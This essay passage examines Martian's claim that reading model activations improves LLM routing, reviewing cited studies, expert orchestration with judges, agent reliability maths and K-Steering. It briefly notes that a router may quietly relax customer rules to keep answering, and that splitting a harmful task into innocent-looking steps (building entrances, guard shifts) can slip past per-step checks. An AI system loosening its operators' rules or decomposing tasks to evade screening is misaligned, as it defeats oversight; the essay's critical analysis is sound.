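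Qwen3.5-122B's activations often predicted other models better than those models' own activations did. In the mixed group, the AUROC for gpt-oss-120b was 0.804 from its own activations and 0.862 from Qwen's. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, the figures were 0.750 and 0.883. If the predictions depended on how a particular model works, its own activations should predict it best. It seems more likely that a capable model produces a better description of the request. This is still prediction from outside, because the router has no information about the predicted model except its past scores.

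Later work points to the same conclusion. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), simple classifiers on the activations of one 7-billion-parameter stand-in model competed with more complex routers. The activations came from the model's 21st layer, so the later layers did not have to run.

In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) used a stand-in with 4 billion parameters to predict cost as well as success. Users of reasoning models are billed for everything the models write, and on one programming benchmark a single model's longest answers were 11 to 121 times as long as its shortest, even after excluding the longest and shortest tenth. On eight of nine datasets, their router cost 9% to 33% less than one that assumed a typical length for each model, at equal accuracy. The stand-in also predicted cost better than a text-embedding model of the same size, so its advantage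 here did not come from size alone. But Milios and Pal found that answer length, too, depends mostly on the problem, and that the models tend to write long answers to the same problems.

### Closed models

Unless the developer grants access, an independent router cannot see a closed model's weights or activations, so it cannot use them to predict the model's behavior, however good interpretability becomes.

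Routers already predict closed models almost as well as open ones, which counts heavily against the strict version of Martian's premise. With Qwen3.5-122B as the reader, Varshney and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.864 for the three closed models in their mixed group and 0.862 to 0.892 for the six open ones.

Closed models also complicate Martian's business case. OpenAI and Anthropic can read their own models' activations and could use them to route requests among those models. If activations prove valuable for routing, large developers will have access to more of them than an independent router company will. Martian's founders, however, expected router companies to have the stronger reason to study models' internals.

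### New models and unfamiliar requests

Martian's best reply is that track records help only when the future resembles the past. A new model has no scores to average, and an unusual request has no close neighbours among past requests. Someone who understood the model could in principle forecast its performance in both cases. Li accepts that more complex methods may be worthwhile when models change quickly or requests are rare.

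The experiments offer this reply little support for new models. Researchers trained all the probes described above on graded answers from the model they wanted to predict, so a model with no graded answers is a problem for probes as well as for kNN. Probes may need fewer examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got solid results from as few as 160 questions, and Milios and Pal added a new model with only 10, though only to predict how long its answers would be. Varshney and colleagues say their router is not meant to guarantee good predictions for models it has never seen.

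A track record is also cheap to build. The models that Milios and Pal used cost between $0.13 and $3.73 per thousand programming problems. The most expensive closed models would cost much more, but a router company has to test each new model only once. To make such tests unnecessary, interpretability researchers would have to predict a model's scores from its weights alone, and none of these studies attempted that.

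The case for looking inside a model is stronger for unfamiliar requests, as the results on cities, birth years and medals suggest. In the first of two further tests, Varshney and colleagues trained routers on science and engineering questions and tested them on the humanities and social sciences. The activation router remained the most accurate, at 88.2%, and lost 0.74 points compared with training on all subjects. The paper's own figures show that kNN lost only 0.43 points, although the paper describes the activation router's loss as the smallest of any router.

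In a second, harder test, the researchers trained the routers without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and then tested them on those questions. The activation router's accuracy fell from 44.3% to 32.9%. Its AUROC of 0.64 was still well above the text-based routers' best of 0.55, which is close to guessing. But one text-based router also reached 32.9% accuracy, so the activation router's better predictions did not lead to better choices than that router's.

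Activations therefore seem to help with some requests that differ from past ones, which supports the weaker version of Martian's premise. But the researchers got these gains by fitting formulas to graded answers, without working out what the models compute. Varshney and colleagues call their evidence correlational and say it identifies no causal mechanism.

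## 2025 and 2026: from safer routing to a research laboratory

By mid-2025, Martian was also promoting routing as a way to control AI, for reasons that did not depend on knowing what models compute. In June, *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argued against relying on ever larger general-purpose models from a few companies. Six of the paper's ten authors, including Upadhyay, worked at Martian. The paper proposed a design called expert orchestration, in which models called judges grade other models' abilities, and routers use the grades to decide where to send each request.

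The authors say they want to identify "what models do well rather than how they work internally". Ginsberg had told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the better someone understands models, "the more effectively you can route between them". The two statements are compatible only if "understanding" is meant in the weak sense of knowing how a model behaves.

### Judges and routers

Each judge measures one quality that users care about, such as factual accuracy, legality, ethics or freedom from bias, usually by grading models' answers to real requests. A router can learn from past grades to predict which model will do best on a new request, and run only that model. Or it can have several models answer and choose the answer a judge grades highest, which costs more.

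The system can also split up a complex request. One model writes a plan, a supervisor model reviews it, and specialised models carry out the steps.

Suppose a landlord asks for a letter ending a tenancy and an estimate of the costs. A planning model divides the work into finding the rules on notice, writing the letter and adding up the costs. The supervisor notices that the plan never establishes where the property is, and adds that step. The router then picks a model for each step. For the letter, it predicts how two judges would grade three models. Quirke and colleagues leave open how to combine several judges, so this example uses a weighted average and ignores price:

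| Model | Legal soundness | Clarity | Equal weights | 80% weight on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| Legal specialist | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cheap model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, the general model scores higher because it writes clearly, but the specialist scores higher if the landlord cares mostly about the law. A judge can check the finished letter, and the router can try another model if the letter fails.

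Quirke and colleagues expect several benefits from this. Users could see how independent judges rate each model and set their own priorities for every request, instead of accepting those chosen by the maker of a single general model. Splitting a task creates points where someone can inspect the work and limits how much any one model controls. An operator can also replace a model that turns out to be untrustworthy.

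The last benefit is the easiest to confirm. Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI platform company Dataiku, told Fortune that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers rethink their dependence on one provider. One technology chief learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone by Monday. A company that already routes between models can handle such a loss much more easily.

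### What a router cannot fix

A router can keep legal questions away from a model that gives bad legal advice, but this doesn't change the model or show why its advice is bad. Without knowing why, nobody can tell whether the model will also give bad advice on subjects that the judges haven't tested.

The judges can be wrong too. Suppose confident citations lead the legal judge in the example to give the general model 0.90 for legal soundness instead of 0.70. That model's score under the landlord's weights rises from 0.75 to 0.91, which is higher than the specialist's. A router that learns from this judge will repeat the mistake on every similar request. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that a router that relies on a judge to accept or reject answers is only as good as that judge.

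Plushcap's *Research Highlight*, an automatic summary of a Martian post, describes Guardian Loop, a project from a hackathon that Martian held with the research group Apart. Efstathios Siatras and Man Kit Chan trained a small Llama model to recognise unsafe prompts, and it was right 85% of the time. If that accuracy holds for harmful and harmless prompts alike, and 10 prompts in 1,000 are harmful, the model will catch eight or nine of them and also flag about 149 harmless ones.

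Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority verdict of independent judges, each right more than half the time, becomes more reliable as judges are added. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and five do so 94.2% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of requests, their majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges there are. Language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. At the same hackathon, Faustino, Avalos and two teammates combined several judges into a system that learns to approximate human preferences. Such a system can weight the judges better, but it can't supply knowledge that they all lack.

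The same problem affects the models that answer the requests. If three models each fail on 5% of requests, independently of one another, a perfect router will have no model that succeeds for only about one request in 8,000. If they all fail on the same requests, it will have none for one request in 20. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialised models will be derived from the same foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. They see this as a strength, because specialisation gets more value out of each foundation model. It is also a safety weakness, because a fault in a foundation model can pass to every model derived from it.

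Similarly, splitting up a request limits the damage any one model can do, but a model that receives only one step is also less likely to detect that the whole task is harmful. For example, a request for a list of a building's entrances and a request for the guards' shift times each look innocent, and only the planner and its supervisor have access to both.

The router becomes a single point of failure, so every request is affected if it breaks or someone tampers with it. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a guide for companies that buy routers, calls a router "an intermediary with discretion". A router may choose the hosting company, the region and the amount of reasoning as well as the model, and some routers rewrite the prompt. Frontier advises buyers to test what happens when the approved model is unavailable, because a router may quietly relax the customer's rules to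 keep returning answers.

This also weakens the argument that orchestration spreads power more widely. Quirke and colleagues concede that orchestration could itself become centralised. Since then, Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter. Frontier reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey and the cloud company DigitalOcean bought Katanemo Labs. Portkey and Katanemo Labs both make software for directing AI traffic. According to Mills, the large AI developers have launched their own model pickers.

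The paper's case is weak on the most serious risks. It suggests that orchestration could reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, sooner than single models would, and that it lets researchers build strong safeguards now. But reaching it sooner also leaves less time to build those safeguards. And a router designed to find the best answer will send the hardest requests to the most capable models, which could also do the most harm.

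Expert orchestration gives customers some control over which model they use and a convenient place to put checks, but the checks themselves have to come from somewhere else.

### The agent that takes 100 steps

The founders had already argued in their 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley that routing makes agents more reliable. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, each building on the ones before. If a model has a 1% error rate, they said, an agent that takes 100 steps will get all of them right only 37% of the time. They concluded that such agents need a router to send each step to the model that will handle it best.

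The arithmetic is correct, since 0.99 to the power 100 is 0.366. But it assumes that errors are independent, that a single one ruins the task, and that nobody corrects any of them. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance that the task ends without an error |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, independent errors, no correction | 37% |
| The same, but a router halves the error rate | 61% |
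| The same as the first row, but checks find and fix nine errors in ten | 90% |
| No errors on nine tasks in ten, a 10% error rate per step on the tenth | 90% |

In the last row the average error rate is still 1%, but the errors fall on a few difficult tasks. The other tasks succeed without a router.

Routing alone would have to remove about nine errors in ten to raise the agent's chance of success to 90%. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the best router removed only about an eighth of the best single model's errors. The same reduction here would raise that chance from 37% to 41%. This comparison is rough because those tests used separate questions, not the steps of a long task, but it suggests that an agent gains more from catching its mistakes than from a better choice of model. A programming agent can catch mistakes by running its code and reading the error messages.

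Martian came closer to this view in January 2026. According to Plushcap's summary of a company post, Martian proposed studying the internals of coding agents during long tasks, partly to predict failures early. If that works, an operator could stop a failing agent or hand its task to another model. Interpretability would then help with routing after all, but only once a model was running.

### Steering a model from inside

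Martian has published research that does use models' internals. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, May 2025) introduced K-Steering, a way to change several aspects of a model's style at once by altering its activations as it generates text.

The usual method is to find one direction in the model's activations for each style. For empathy, for example, researchers can subtract the average activations for other answers from the average for empathetic ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model more empathetic. To combine two styles, researchers average their directions, but the styles often interfere with each other.

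K-Steering replaces the fixed directions with a small neural network, trained to recognise every style from the activations. It then works like this:

1. The network reads the model's current activations, a, and scores each style.
2. A loss L falls when the wanted styles score higher and rises when the unwanted ones do.
3. The method computes the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction that would increase L fastest.
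4. It moves the activations the other way: a′ = a − α∇L, where α sets the strength.

If there were only two activations, (2, 1), with a gradient of (−0.5, 0.2) and an α of 2, the new activations would be (3, 0.6). The gradient depends on the current activations, so the change can differ from one sentence to the next.

The researchers tested this on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using questions that a model could answer in six different tones. They chose the largest α that still left the text coherent, according to GPT-4o mini. A separate classifier then read the activations in the model's last layer and estimated how strongly the wanted tones were present. The table gives the average increase in its probability for K-Steering, followed by the better of two older methods:

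| Tones at once | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.24 |
| Two | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Three | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.07 |

K-Steering, which was designed to combine tones, usually did better, but its effect shrank quickly as the number of tones grew. It lost on Mistral with two tones, according to Oozeer and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it won or tied everywhere.

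They also had a language model judge the actual text in 15 cases where the classifier measured the biggest difference between K-Steering and the standard averaging method. The judge picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of them. This is weak support, since chance alone would produce at least that many matches about 15% of the time. More encouragingly, K-Steering left accuracy on a small set of exam questions unchanged, while the averaging method lowered Llama's from 57.3% to 52.8% with two tones.

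None of this helps a router predict which model will answer a request best. K-Steering changes how one model writes. It needs access to that model's activations, so a router company could not use it on closed models. It could at most give a router more options by turning one open model into several versions with different styles. *Beyond Monoliths*, which shares several authors with the steering paper, lists steering among the repairs that can fix one problem in a model but cause another.

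The hackathon with Apart was meant to connect routing and interpretability more closely, and Apart advertised it as "Mechanistic Router Interpretability". Guardian Loop examined its judge's neurons and layers, but that judge screens prompts for safety and does not compare the models that might answer them.

### The $1 million prize

In December 2025, Martian offered $1 million in prizes and grants for interpretability research, especially on models that write code. Martian's post about the field's main problems reads very differently from its launch announcement, which had presented mechanistic interpretability as ready for commercial use.

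Martian wrote that a sceptic could reasonably call much of this research useless, and that the research had produced few tools that engineers rely on. As one example, it cited Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at a safety task. Martian had earlier presented sparse autoencoders as a case of model mapping. It also called the field's successes narrow. For instance, researchers have identified the part of GPT-2 that completes one kind of template sentence, but this does not explain how the model handles pronouns in realistic text.

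Another worry was scale, because detailed analysis of even a tiny model takes enormous effort. Most methods also study a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model works through a problem over many passes, so someone could understand each pass and still not know how the whole system reaches its answer.

Others in the field had similar doubts. A week before the post, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly.

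Martian asked researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as linear probes and clever prompting, and to count a method as successful only if it works best. This is a good standard, but the company's own launch did not meet it. The post suggests several practical tests for interpretability, including finding backdoors and helping auditors, but does not include choosing between models.

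Martian said it was still exploring category theory as a foundation for interpretability. It also described interpretability as the inverse of program synthesis, the automatic writing of code from a description of what the code should do. This view is close to the founders' 2024 hope of decompiling a model into a program.

### Prediction without understanding

The post also gives a new reason for seeking understanding: "the advantage of explanation over prediction is generalization". Martian argued that people can build a bridge without Newton's laws, but they won't arrive at a combustion engine by building more bridges.

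In 2023 the founders had argued that prediction requires understanding. On the newer view, people can often predict well from experience alone, and they need an explanation when they face unfamiliar cases. This fits the routing experiments much better, but it removes the main reason to treat a successful router as evidence of understanding. A router may handle ordinary requests well even if its builders can't explain how the models work.

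Understanding models' internals could still matter for new models and unusual requests, but Martian has not published a test of whether its explanations predict performance in those cases better than a simple probe does.

Martian soon changed how it described itself. In a copy of its home page from January 2026, Martian still called the router its flagship tool, said developers at more than 300 companies trusted it, and promised to advance AI safety through "Model Mapping Research". In a copy from May, Martian described a team of researchers who had left large AI companies to study machine intelligence, and mentioned neither routing nor model mapping. It now divided its work into measurement, explanation and application.

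The May page replaces the combustion engine with a steam engine and says that building one requires Newton's laws. This is a poor example. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824. Engineers improved steam engines for generations largely by trial and error, and the theory grew out of their work. If AI follows the same pattern, people will build useful systems before they can explain them.

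Martian's recent publications suggest an interest in programming agents. Plushcap lists posts on ARES, open-source software for training coding agents, and on Code Review Bench, a test of how well AI reviews code.

The fate of the router business is less clear. *Martian*, a personal note online in August 2026, says that routing continues under a separate initiative called Thesean AI, but Martian does not appear to have publicly confirmed this. Fortune did not mention Martian in its survey of router companies that month, although Frontier's November guide to the market still included it.
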